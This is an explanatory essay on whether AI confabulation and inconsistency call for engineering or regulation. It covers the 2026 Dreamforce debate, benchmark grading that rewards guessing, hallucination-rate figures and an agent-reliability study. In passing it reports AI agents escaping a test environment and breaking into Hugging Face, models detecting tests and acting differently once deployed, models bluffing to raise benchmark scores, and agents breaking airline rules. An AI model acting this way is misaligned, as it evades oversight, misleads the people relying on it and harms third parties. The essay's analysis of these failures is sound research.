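# Is AI unreliability an engineering problem or a regulatory one?

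## The claim that AI unreliability needs engineering, not new laws

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and most writing and coding assistants, produce false statements as fluently as true ones, and can answer the same question differently at different times. The people who build, sell, study and regulate these systems disagree about what kind of problem this is. Some see it as a technical fault, like many others in the history of computing, that companies can manage by building checks and limits around the model, so new regulation is unnecessary or beside the point. Others argue that companies build, test and maintain such checks only where a law, court, profession or regulator requires it.

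Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, gave the best-known statement of the first view on 15 September 2026 at Dreamforce, the software company Salesforce's yearly conference in San Francisco. "We don't need any new laws. We don't need new regulations," he said, as reported by Stanciuc (2026) in *"We don't need any new laws," Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*. He told the audience that safety is an engineering problem, not a legal one. Infobae's *No necesitamos nuevas leyes ni nuevas regulaciones* (2026) reports his argument that AI, though complicated, is still a computing system, so people can control it because they built its hardware and software, and existing laws apply to it. According to Financial Express' *AI safety debate takes centre stage at Dreamforce*, he wanted companies to build proper test environments, test thoroughly and hold back anything they did not trust.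 He expected market forces to keep companies disciplined.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, had spoken earlier in the same keynote. Three days before, he had published an essay arguing that the industry should improve its most capable models more slowly. On stage he said that when a carmaker's rival has an accident with its brakes, the carmaker should look at its own record first, and the industry should then agree on common standards and take them abroad. "Let's invest more in safety," he said, according to Kelly (2026) in *Dreamforce 2026 showed AI safety is the new big tech battleground*. Sam Altman of OpenAI, who appeared later that day, mostly sided with Amodei. Marc Benioff, the host, told the industry to regulate itself or get sued, which became the headline of an interview by Herrera (2026), *Salesforce's Marc Benioff to AI industry*.

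So the two men were arguing about slightly different things. Amodei was talking about pace, and his plan consists largely of steps companies would take themselves. Gabriela Ramos's *What Amodei's call for an AI pause gets wrong* critically describes the plan's three parts: independent evaluators working inside the companies, common safety standards from a new industry organisation, and international cooperation that includes China. In June, though, Amodei had called for "more serious and binding regulation" like that of cars, aircraft and drugs. The Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) treats that call with some suspicion, arguing that the industry likes the regulation it has designed itself.

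A run of security incidents prompted all this, mainly one in July in which OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. A chatbot that invents a date is a much less serious problem, but Huang's argument covered any product whose functionality, capability or safety its maker doubts, and that includes a product that states falsehoods.

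### The terms of the dispute

Confabulation, which many writers call hallucination, is a false statement that a model produces as if it were fact. For example, a model might say that a little-known botanist died on 14 March 1871, although no record gives that date. Inconsistency means that the same system gives different results on the same task, or on the same task reworded. A chatbot might say that a lease clause allows the tenant to sublet, then say the opposite an hour later when given the same clause and question. Either fault can occur without the other. A model can give the same wrong date a hundred times in a row, in which case repeating the question won't reveal the error.

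A layer is anything that people add around a model to prevent, catch or limit its errors. Examples include a program that checks whether every court case cited in a draft exists, a vote among several runs of the same model, a limit on which files an agent may open, and a nurse who reads the AI's note before it enters the record. Sometimes the company that makes the model (the developer) adds the layer, but often the company that uses the model in a product or service (the deployer) does.

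Regulation means binding public rules that a government body sets before harm happens and then enforces. Liability is a legal duty, decided by courts, to pay for harm after it has happened. An institution is any lasting body or practice that makes people follow rules, including regulators, courts, professions, standards bodies and insurers. In 1884, for example, a court order effectively ended hydraulic gold mining in California, which had wrecked much of the Sacramento Valley, and the legislature had no part in it. Someone who rejects new regulation may therefore still rely heavily on another kind of institution, as Huang does.

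### Three steps, and a gap between them

Applied to unreliable output, the engineering claim has three steps:

1. The fault is technical in origin.
2. Layers can reduce the errors, or the harm they do, enough for the use in question.
3. Therefore new regulation is not needed.

Hardly anyone in the dispute denies that AI unreliability has technical origins. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby (2025) even call everything a language model produces a hallucination, because a model that didn't hallucinate would only be searching its training data. Later training suppresses the useless and harmful hallucinations, but imperfectly, because there are a huge number of defects and each is rare. One might object that the amount of guessing also depends on what a developer chose to reward in training, which would make the origins partly commercial.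 Even without that objection, technical origins do little to settle whether new laws are needed, since worn brakes have technical origins too and cars have both engineers and regulators.

Whether layers reduce errors enough is an empirical question whose answer will vary by use. It depends on whether something outside the model can tell right answers from wrong ones at a price somebody will pay. Bloomfield and Rushby caution that ordinary software can check some AI output, but in many uses the checking itself needs more AI. They say the checker should then be a different kind of system from the model and demonstrably more reliable. For open-ended office work, it is hard to specify what a correct result is.

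If both of these steps hold, companies can make their products reliable enough. The conclusion that new laws are unnecessary also depends on the premise that companies will build, test and maintain adequate layers without a new rule requiring them to. Huang supplied that premise at Dreamforce when he brought in market forces.

A little arithmetic shows what that premise requires. Let *c* be the cost of a layer per answer, *d* the amount by which it lowers the chance of a harmful error, and *H* the harm that such an error does, in money. The layer is worth having, for everybody taken together, when

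*d* × *H* > *c*.

But the company does not bear all of the harm. If the share that comes back to it is *s*, through lost customers, lawsuits or a damaged name, then a company that looks only at its own costs will build the layer when

*s* × *d* × *H* > *c*.

In a hypothetical case, an assistant gives advice on drug doses, and a checker costs 2 cents per answer. The checker prevents one harmful error in every 100,000 answers, and each such error does $10,000 worth of harm, so it prevents 10 cents of harm per answer and is worth the money. If the company bears all of that harm, it will buy the checker. If it bears a tenth, the checker saves it only 1 cent per answer, and it will not. The checker works equally well whatever share *s* of the harm the company bears, but the company will not buy it if *s* is below one fifth.

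Much of the disagreement between Huang and his critics can be restated as a disagreement about the size of *s*. There are reasons to think it is often small. The person harmed may not be the customer. The harm may also be hard to trace. Gondwe (2026), in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, raises this objection to Google's proposal to create a special body for the most advanced models and leave ordinary chatbots to existing consumer, employment, privacy and copyright law. Gondwe argues that most of those laws focus on a specific act and a clearly injured party, whereas dependence on a system builds up gradually over many decisions. Finally, some harm may be too large for anyone to pay for. Insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume that money can make up for the damage afterwards, as Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress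 Acts* points out. This last concern is about catastrophes and applies much less to a wrong date or an invented quotation.

Competition can push companies in the same direction. A company willing to pay for a layer may be afraid to if its rivals skip it and ship sooner. In a passage of his essay that Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* reproduces, Amodei warns of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". Altman raised the same problem at Dreamforce when he objected to companies that promise to be responsible only if their rivals are.

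None of this proves that regulation is the answer. A rule can require the wrong layer, or keep requiring it after the technology has changed. City Journal's *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation* argues that nobody in government can or should try to work out what to regulate, and that the richest firms may end up writing the rules. If layers turn out not to work for some use, a statute cannot make them work, though it can prohibit using the model for that purpose. *s* can also rise without a regulator if courts award damages or customers leave.

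Almost any example of a company behaving well by its own choice is also difficult to use as evidence, because the prospect of a law may have influenced that choice. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American nuclear firms set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which experts from each firm inspect the others. In the Los Angeles Times commentary *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), David Victor, who sits on the institute's advisory board, credits it with making the industry safer and more profitable. This seems to support Huang, but Victor argues that industries regulate themselves because they fear disaster and fear that government will impose something more onerous, and he suspects that American government can no longer make that threat credible for AI. The law professor Aram Gavoor, whom City Journal quotes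 in favour of self-regulation, likewise writes that companies adopt it partly to stave off government intervention.

### What Huang relies on

Huang has also supported some regulation. In June 2026 he told the Associated Press, in its paraphrase, that AI needs government regulation and safety standards. He compared AI to the car, to which society adjusted with sidewalks, crosswalks and a norm that children do not play in the street. Eight days after Dreamforce, he told Ezra Klein of the New York Times in a podcast interview that AI companies should get no relief from antitrust or product liability law, and that he would "absolutely add more regulation" if rules for self-driving cars were missing, according to CNA's *AI firms should not get regulatory waivers, Nvidia CEO says on podcast*. Dina's *'Don't ship the product'* (2026) reports that he also backed auditors. He said he would shut down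 a laboratory that could not contain its experiments, and he cited civil and criminal liability as the reason its owners should care. "I'm saying that we have lots of laws and regulations. Apply it," he said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'*.

Perhaps he changed his mind between June and September. A more charitable and probably better reading is that he accepts rules for particular products, such as robotaxis, but rejects a blanket regime for AI. On that reading, he does have an answer to the problem of incentives. Existing liability law makes companies pay for harm, customers abandon bad products, and together these pressures keep *s* high enough. This is a claim about how courts and markets behave rather than about engineering, and courts have begun to test it in suits over what chatbots told people.

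Huang gave his best example in October to Kahn and Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang wants 'no incidents' of AI cybersecurity*. In the early years of the consumer internet, clicking on a website could infect a computer with a virus. Browser makers responded by isolating each site from the rest of the machine, and they didn't need a browser safety law to do it. Infobae gives an example on the other side. In 2024 a fault at the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers across many industries and stopped thousands of flights, although the company had strong commercial reasons to avoid it. Infobae also notes that Nvidia's growth depends on selling AI systems, and that new rules could slow those sales. This is a reason to check Huang's argument carefully, but it doesn't make him wrong. Amodei and Altman also have commercial interests in the outcome, and critics such as the former White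 House adviser David Sacks accuse their companies of trying to entrench a duopoly.

### Those who would not leave it to the companies

In *Slippery slop*, Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, starts from almost the same position as Huang. She writes that AI companies are already subject to product liability law, consumer protection law and the general duty not to act negligently, and that several judges have let suits against them go forward. She wants enforcers to use those laws at once, including against individual executives. But she also wants Congress to legislate, and suggests mandatory testing of advanced systems and truly independent supervision. Her reason is Meta's record of voluntary self-governance, which began around 2018. She says the measures served mainly to keep government away, and that jury trials later revealed that the company had concealed evidence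 of harm to children and teenagers.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, states his conclusion in the title of *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*. Brookings' *With AI we need both competition and safety*, which he wrote with Blair Levin in 2024, gives the underlying argument that without enforceable standards for everyone, some firms will cut corners for profit and the rest of society will suffer the consequences of their unsafe products. This restates the arithmetic of *s* in words and adds competition. However, Wheeler does not seem to want officials to design layers. At a December 2025 panel covered in Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025), he called for a move away from industrial-era rules and towards frameworks that define companies' obligations and manage risks across the whole system.

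David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, where he oversaw the safety reports for 12 product launches and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for dangerous capabilities. In an essay for The Atlantic, summarised in The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*, he argues that the leading laboratories should use redundant safeguards, as aviation and nuclear power do, so that an ordinary human mistake cannot lead to disaster. He blames the recent incidents on the speed and looseness with which people at the laboratories operate. His remedy is an engineering one, and in the summary he calls for no new statute. However, aviation and nuclear power both work under licensing regulators, and he describes a company that knew about layered safeguards but did not build enough of them. He also says that models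 are getting better at detecting tests and may behave differently once in use, which bears directly on Huang's advice to test until confident.

For now, the American government has sided with the companies. President Trump opposes government regulation of AI. At the White House on 29 September 2026, six AI and chip firms signed a voluntary, nonbinding commitment covering internal controls and outside reviewers.

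### Why a reliable part is not a safe system

Some engineers object to calling a model itself safe or unsafe, as both camps tend to do. In *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, Jeffrey Snover (2026) argues that it makes no sense to ask whether a single hard disk is safe, even when its specifications are known. A system that keeps a hospital's only patient records on that disk is unsafe, but a system using the same disk can be very safe if it keeps copies in three distant data centres and checks their integrity regularly. If all the copies were in Miami, one hurricane could destroy them. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which parts that looked independent fail together for the same reason. Snover treats an AI model as a component like the disk. A model restricted to answering "hot dog" or "not hot dog" will put nobody in hospital, however often it is wrong, but the same model could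 harm patients if it gave diagnoses in a rural emergency room with no doctor present.

Snover wrote the essay after a workshop at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on STAMP, a method of safety analysis that the engineer Nancy Leveson developed there. STAMP analysts begin with the losses that the people affected want to avoid and ask which constraints on the whole system would prevent them. The central distinction in Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) is between reliability and safety, neither of which guarantees the other. Reliability is how dependably something meets its specification. Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm, and it is a property of a whole system in its setting.

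One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that sensors in the legs gave a brief false signal as the legs unfolded, which engineers knew could happen. The software registered the signal as touchdown and shut off the engines, as it was instructed to do on landing, while the craft was still in the air. The accident came from how the parts interacted, since no part had broken and the software did what its written requirements called for.

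Bloomfield and Rushby make the equivalent point for AI, writing that some of the harm will come from a system's capabilities and not from its failures. A model that always explains correctly how to make a biological weapon is highly reliable. Eliminating every confabulation would not reduce that danger and might increase it. Conversely, a model that confabulates fairly often can serve well in a system where something catches the false statements or where they do not matter. Snover contrasts a chatbot that invents a film quotation with a system that invents a dose of medicine.

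Snover's argument moves attention from the model to the engineering around it, but it is not clear support for Huang, because Snover says little about law beyond counting the Senate hearings among the results of the category error. He is writing for engineers, and he tells them to stop waiting for somebody to certify a model as safe. He acknowledges that the work is unfinished. Engineers can tell when a disk is about to fail, but they cannot yet tell when a model is about to confabulate, and no developer supplies failure rates like those that come with a disk. A regulator could require developers to publish such rates.

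Someone can accept that AI unreliability is an engineering problem and still want legal requirements, as Bloomfield and Rushby do. They share Snover's starting point and want engineers to treat the model as an untrusted black box and check it from outside while it runs. Under the heading of mandating resilience, they also ask policymakers to "incentivize or require" external monitoring, diverse components, partitions between parts, and mechanisms that fail safely, especially in high-risk uses. They would apply the rules to the deployed system and its setting, because they think that is where safety is found. Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in safety-critical systems at the AI Now Institute, makes the related argument that safety standards already exist and authorities should enforce them on AI.

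### Four questions for any case

Specific cases might settle how large *s* is or whether a given layer works, but general arguments like these will not. Four questions make the cases comparable.

1. *How often did errors occur before the layer or the rule came in, and how often afterwards?* A low error rate on its own may only mean that the task was easy. The comparison also has to concern errors that matter in that setting, since a falling error rate and a safer system are different things.

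2. *What caught the errors?* It might have been a checker, a second run of the model, a professional reading the output, or an opponent in court with a motive to look. If the person who suffered the harm was the first to notice, there was no working layer.

3. *Who paid for the catching, and why?* This is the test of the missing premise about incentives. Motives are hard to observe from outside, so the timing often has to serve: whether the layer came before or after a lawsuit, a rule or the threat of one, and whether the same company bothers with it in places where nobody requires it.

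4. *Who bore the errors that got through?* Where the company bore them, it had its own reasons to build a better layer. Where they fell on a patient, a passenger or a stranger whose name appeared in a false sentence, the reasons had to come from somewhere else.

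## Training models to say they do not know

The most direct way to deal with confabulation is to train the model to answer when it has the facts and abstain when it lacks them. If developers could do this, everyone who relies on the model would need fewer checks on its answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known account of why this is hard. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. The team asked a leading model from the Chinese company DeepSeek for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

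### Why rare facts come out wrong

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns from an enormous body of text which words are likely to follow which. Falsehoods in that text cause some of the model's errors, but Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model would make errors even if every sentence in the text were true.

The proof goes through an easier task. Imagine a yes/no test in which half the items are true statements from the training text and half are random false ones, and the test-taker has to mark each item valid or invalid. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every possible statement. Statements above a certain cutoff count as "valid", and the rest as "invalid". The theorem links the model's mistakes on this test to the falsehoods it produces when it writes:

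error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − (a small correction) − δ

The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecast a 30% chance. The requirement for a model here is weaker, only that the share of its output above the cutoff should match the share of real text above it. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because whenever the two shares differ, the model could predict the text better by scaling some of its probabilities up or down.

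An example shows where the factor of 2 comes from. Suppose that 20% of the statements in real text concern facts the model had no way to learn, such as the birthdays of obscure people. The model gives each of these true statements a low probability, so it marks them invalid. Since true statements make up half the test, its error rate is 10%. Because the model is calibrated, 20% of the statements it writes are also low-probability ones. Each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so nearly all of that 20% is false, which makes the error rate in writing about twice the rate on the test.

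A statistical method of Alan Turing's can estimate how many facts are unlearnable in this way. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 sightings, and 20 of them were of species she saw only once, the chance that her next bird belongs to a species new to her is about 20%. Kalai and colleagues apply this method to facts, extending a result that Kalai and Vempala proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound subtracts a few small terms, which lower it to about 19% for a perfectly calibrated model and a billion training examples.

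The theorem still applies when developers add many examples of "I don't know" to the training text, so the errors remain. A pretrained model imitates its text, so it says "I don't know" about as often as the text does, and that rate has little to do with what the model has failed to learn.

The account fits the fact that models rarely get national capitals wrong, since every capital appears in the training text many times. It fits references to books and articles less well. Authors publicise their work, so most titles should appear repeatedly, yet invented references have been one of the most notorious kinds of confabulation. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the work published in *Nature*, suggests that a neural network is a worse store of titles than a database. That may be right, but it is a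 different and looser explanation than the one about rare facts. The paper explains miscounted letters in a similar way. Models process text in chunks rather than letter by letter, so the DeepSeek model counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while a related model trained to reason step by step spelled the word out and found one.

### How grading rewards guessing

After pretraining, developers train the model further, partly to suppress falsehoods, and several of their techniques work to some extent. The harder question is why the problem persists after years of effort by companies with strong reasons to fix it.

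Kalai and colleagues attribute models' guessing to the way they are tested. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions, and most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a poor guess therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. A model with a 10% chance of being right expects 0.1 points from guessing and 0 from abstaining. Students also guess in multiple-choice exams, but outside school bluffing gets them into trouble. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave a little.

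Scores matter because developers use them to choose among training data, methods and finished models. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the research, gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost everything, getting 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on the other 52%. Ranked by accuracy alone, o4-mini comes out ahead, even though it was wrong almost three times as often.

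### A price for wrong answers

The proposed remedy is to make wrong answers cost something. The grader chooses a confidence threshold *t* between 0 and 1. A right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*). If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score from answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 70% it expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should abstain. The 10% guess that paid under plain accuracy now loses 2.6 points on average. With *t* = 0.9 the penalty rises to 9, and *t* = 0 brings back ordinary grading.

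With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, the SimpleQA figures give GPT-5-thinking-mini a score of −4 per hundred questions and o4-mini −51, which reverses their ranking. With a penalty of 3 points, they score −56 and −201, both lower than the 0 a model would get by refusing to answer anything.

Penalties for wrong answers are not new for AI or for people. The American SAT once had them, and Kalai and colleagues also mention several Indian entrance exams. Their proposal adds that each question should state its penalty, so that a model can learn to be bold or careful as the situation requires. Inventing a weight limit for a lift, for example, could do much more harm than inventing a meaning for an acronym. They also propose putting the penalties into the mainstream benchmarks that developers already compete on. A separate honesty test won't help much if every other test still rewards guessing.

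In the Nature version, the researchers tried this on four models, using the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. As a simple remedy for confabulation, they had each model answer twice and then judge whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the model kept the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. This cut the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 49% to 42%, which would make it look worse on a leaderboard. But its score with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer rose from 0.05 to 0.28, because its wrong answers fell from 44% of questions to 14%. The other three models, from Google, xAI and Anthropic, showed the same pattern. When the researchers stated the scoring in the question, the remedy raised every model's score, even where there was no penalty, because the model then used the second attempt to pick the better answer.

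Telling GPT-5 about the penalty, with no other remedy, raised its score from 0.05 to 0.18. So some of its guessing was a response to the exam conditions, as the theory predicts. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero unless they used the remedy. They kept answering when they should have abstained, even though the instructions included the penalty for a mistake. A fair grading scheme can reward a model for acting on its uncertainty, but the model still needs to estimate that uncertainty well.

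The scheme has other limits, some of which Kalai and colleagues point out. Users rarely state a confidence threshold. Sorting answers into right, wrong and abstained works much better for a question about a date than for a biography, which may contain forty claims, two of them false. Web search does not remove the incentive to guess, because a model still gains by guessing when its search finds nothing useful.

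### Must language models confabulate?

If confabulation were unavoidable, training could only limit the damage. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, offer a proof that it is unavoidable. They imagine a simplified world in which every question has exactly one correct answer, given by some computable function (one that a computer program can work out). They define a model as hallucinating if, at every stage of its training, it fails to give the correct answer to at least one question.

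The proof uses the diagonal argument, which Georg Cantor devised to show that some infinite sets are bigger than others:

1. List all the models of some broad class, at every stage of their training, as rows of a table.
2. List all possible questions as columns, and fill in each model's answers.
3. Go down the diagonal and define the "truth" so that the correct answer to question 1 differs from what model 1 gave, the correct answer to question 2 differs from what model 2 gave, and so on.

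Every model in the table is now wrong about something. A variation on the argument makes each of them wrong on infinitely many questions. Since the class can consist of a single model, this result applies to every computable model. More data or a better design would not prevent this. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from this that models cannot fully correct themselves, so outside aids and human review are indispensable.

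The mathematics is sound, but it supports less than the title suggests. The proof constructs a truth designed to defeat the models, so it doesn't show how often a model will be wrong about the questions people actually ask. A set of errors can be infinite and still be a vanishing share of all questions, just as there are infinitely many square numbers but they get rarer among the whole numbers as you count higher. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes a similar argument.

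The theorem's more important weakness is its definition of hallucination. If only one answer is correct, Xu and colleagues would count "I don't know" as a hallucination, even in reply to a question about an obscure botanist. For most purposes this is the wrong way to classify it, because an honest abstention is merely unhelpful, while a false statement presented as fact can mislead someone. The theorem rules out a model that is always right about everything, but people don't need such a model.

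Kalai and colleagues reply with a simple counterexample, a system that answers questions using a fixed database of answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It will give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, and it will never confabulate. Their own theorem implies that such a system cannot be calibrated the way pretrained models are, but later training can and does move models away from calibration. They conclude that errors are inevitable only for models that have had no training after pretraining.

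This reply is logically sound, but a lookup table is far from a useful assistant. The main drawback of abstaining is that the model withholds some answers that would have been right. Kalai and colleagues themselves cite proofs, by Kleinberg and Mullainathan among others, that for many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. So developers can reduce confabulation as far as they like if they accept a narrower model. The recent test results give some idea of how much narrower it would be in practice.

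### The figures in autumn 2026

The most useful public figures come from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently. Its test *AA-Omniscience v1.1* asks factual questions about business, law, health, software and other fields. The "hallucination rate" it reports covers only the questions that the model did not get fully right, and is the share of those that it answered wrongly rather than partly right or not at all. A rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of those questions, not that half of all its answers were false.

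In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), the firm put this rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, the setting at which it reasons longest. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gave 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

A low rate can be cheap to achieve. A model that refused every question would score a perfect 0%. In September the lowest rate on the firm's board, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, apparently a very small model. So the rate has to be read together with accuracy. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which is in effect the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones per hundred questions. From these published figures one can work out roughly how three of the leading models divided their answers:

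| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Score if a wrong answer costs 1 | Score if a wrong answer costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 54 | 45 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 48 | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 46 | 2 |

(The numbers are per hundred questions, and rounding keeps some rows from adding up to exactly 100.)

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model on the leaderboard, but by this calculation it gave a wrong answer to about two thirds of the questions it did not get right. It got about 9 more questions right per hundred than Gemini 4 Carbon, and about 17 more wrong. Someone who is brainstorming or will check every answer anyway might well prefer Fable. But Carbon is far ahead with a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, which suits uses where a model should answer only if it is at least 75% sure. The comparison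 is a little unfair to the Claude models, since they might have abstained more if the questions had stated that penalty.

In November 2024, Jensen Huang thought a solution to AI hallucination was some years off, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says solving AI hallucination problems is 'several years away'*. In February 2026 he told CNBC, "AI became super useful, no longer hallucinating." The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang claims AI no longer hallucinates, apparently hallucinating himself* calls this plainly false. The autumn results confirm that it was, since models newer and better than the ones he was talking about still hallucinate. The article allows that he may have meant "rarely enough that it's barely noticeable". That claim is more defensible, because Artificial Analysis tests recall with questions that exclude those that had become too easy, while most everyday questions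 concern facts that models have seen thousands of times. But The Decoder overstates its case when it treats confabulation as an unavoidable product of how language models are built, since Gemini 4 Carbon, also a language model, gave about 5 wrong answers in a hundred on the same hard test.

### Who would reward a model for abstaining?

Rates between 4% and 59% among well-funded companies suggest that the amount of guessing is partly a choice, though companies may also differ in their skill at getting a model to estimate its own uncertainty. OpenAI's record also suggests that choice plays a part. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that its rate had dropped to 51% from its predecessor's 92%, while accuracy rose only modestly, a pattern that more knowledge alone would not explain. The 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra two months later looks like a step back, but Artificial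 Analysis revised the test in between, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. OpenAI did not need a scientific breakthrough or new legislation to achieve the earlier 41-point drop.

This partly supports both sides of the dispute. Developers can reduce the fault themselves, but one engineering team cannot carry out the remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose alone. A developer that trains its model to abstain falls in every ranking that counts only right answers, and its rivals have no reason to follow. The people who write benchmarks and run leaderboards would have to change the rules for everyone at once, which would require an institution but not legislation.

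Some of this has begun. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Artificial Analysis dropped three older benchmarks from its overall index, including the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro, and added three new ones, including AA-Omniscience. MMLU-Pro was one of the nine benchmarks that gave no credit for abstaining. The firm also runs a test of legal work in which a document with a material hallucination gets no credit, even if the rest is perfect. However, the net score on AA-Omniscience deducts only 1 point for a wrong answer, so it rewards any guess with a better than even chance of being right. That threshold would be dangerously low for questions about drug doses.

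Benchmarks can push developers only if buyers care about the results. Some seem to, since The Decoder reports that unreliable output makes companies slow to adopt AI. OpenAI apparently considers a low rate a selling point, because it included one in the launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra. But Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) found that OpenAI changed the advertised rate from 4.2% to 2% within hours on launch day and kept revising it afterwards. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate. Artificial Analysis, using its own questions and definition, put the same model at 51%. Both numbers may be correct, but a customer who sees only the 2% cannot easily compare it with another company's figure.

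The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* observed in September 2025 that there was an enormous market for a chatbot that did not make things up, yet three years of competition for it had brought only moderate improvement. Progress since then has been faster but uneven. A model that guesses often can still rank highly. OpenAI's new model came second in Artificial Analysis's overall ranking in November with a guessing rate of 59%.

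One likely reason is that buyers notice refusals more readily than errors. A refusal annoys them immediately, while a wrong date looks just like a right one, and the user finds out later or never. In the earlier arithmetic, *s*, the share of the harm that comes back to the developer, is small for errors that nobody traces, whereas an abstention hurts the developer immediately. A law firm or a bank can correct for this by testing models before buying, and published figures such as those from Artificial Analysis make that easier. Someone using a free chatbot to look up a side effect probably will not test it, and is also the person harmed if the answer is wrong.

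## Inconsistent results and the use of repeated runs

A model that has learned to abstain may still answer the same question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. Most benchmark results don't show this, because they are averages over many questions from a single run. Suppose an agent succeeds at 80% of its tasks. It might always succeed at the same 80% and always fail at the rest, or it might have an 80% chance of succeeding at each task. A company can give the tasks the first agent fails to people, but it can't do that with the second, because nobody knows in advance which tasks will go wrong.

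### Measuring inconsistency

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) set out to measure this difference. They tested 15 models, released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as browsing the web and handling files. In τ-bench, the agent does customer service for an airline, changing bookings and issuing refunds. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier check had found errors in the other 24.

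Each agent attempted every task five times. The team also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, and changed details such as the names of data fields. They scored the agents on consistency (whether repeated runs give similar results), robustness (whether performance holds up under these changes), predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success) and safety, which they defined narrowly as how often an agent breaks set rules and how bad the consequences are.

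Their main measure of consistency is simple. If an agent succeeds on a share *p* of its runs at a task, the task scores

(2*p* − 1)²,

and the final figure is the average over all tasks. An agent that succeeds on four runs out of five gets (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. That may look harsh, but an agent with an 80% chance each time has only about a 33% chance of five successes in a row. Failing all five times earns a perfect 1, just as succeeding all five times does, so the score means little without the accuracy beside it. Five runs are also rather few. By the same formula, an agent that tossed a coin on every task would average about 0.2, when ideally it would get 0.

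Over the 24 months the models became much more accurate, but their overall reliability rose only slightly, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents often failed tasks they had solved on another run. They usually chose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to reach a solution. Most agents coped well when a tool crashed, but many did worse when the team merely rephrased a request, as a customer might by writing "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

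Newer models made some real progress that the small overall gain doesn't show. The overall score weights consistency, robustness and predictability equally, and two of the three robustness measures had little room to rise because most models were already near the maximum. Newer models were noticeably better at matching their stated confidence to their success rate, though not always at telling which particular tasks they had failed. They also broke the airline's rules much less often, but this doesn't count towards the overall score because Rabanser and colleagues left safety out, fearing that an average would hide a rare disaster.

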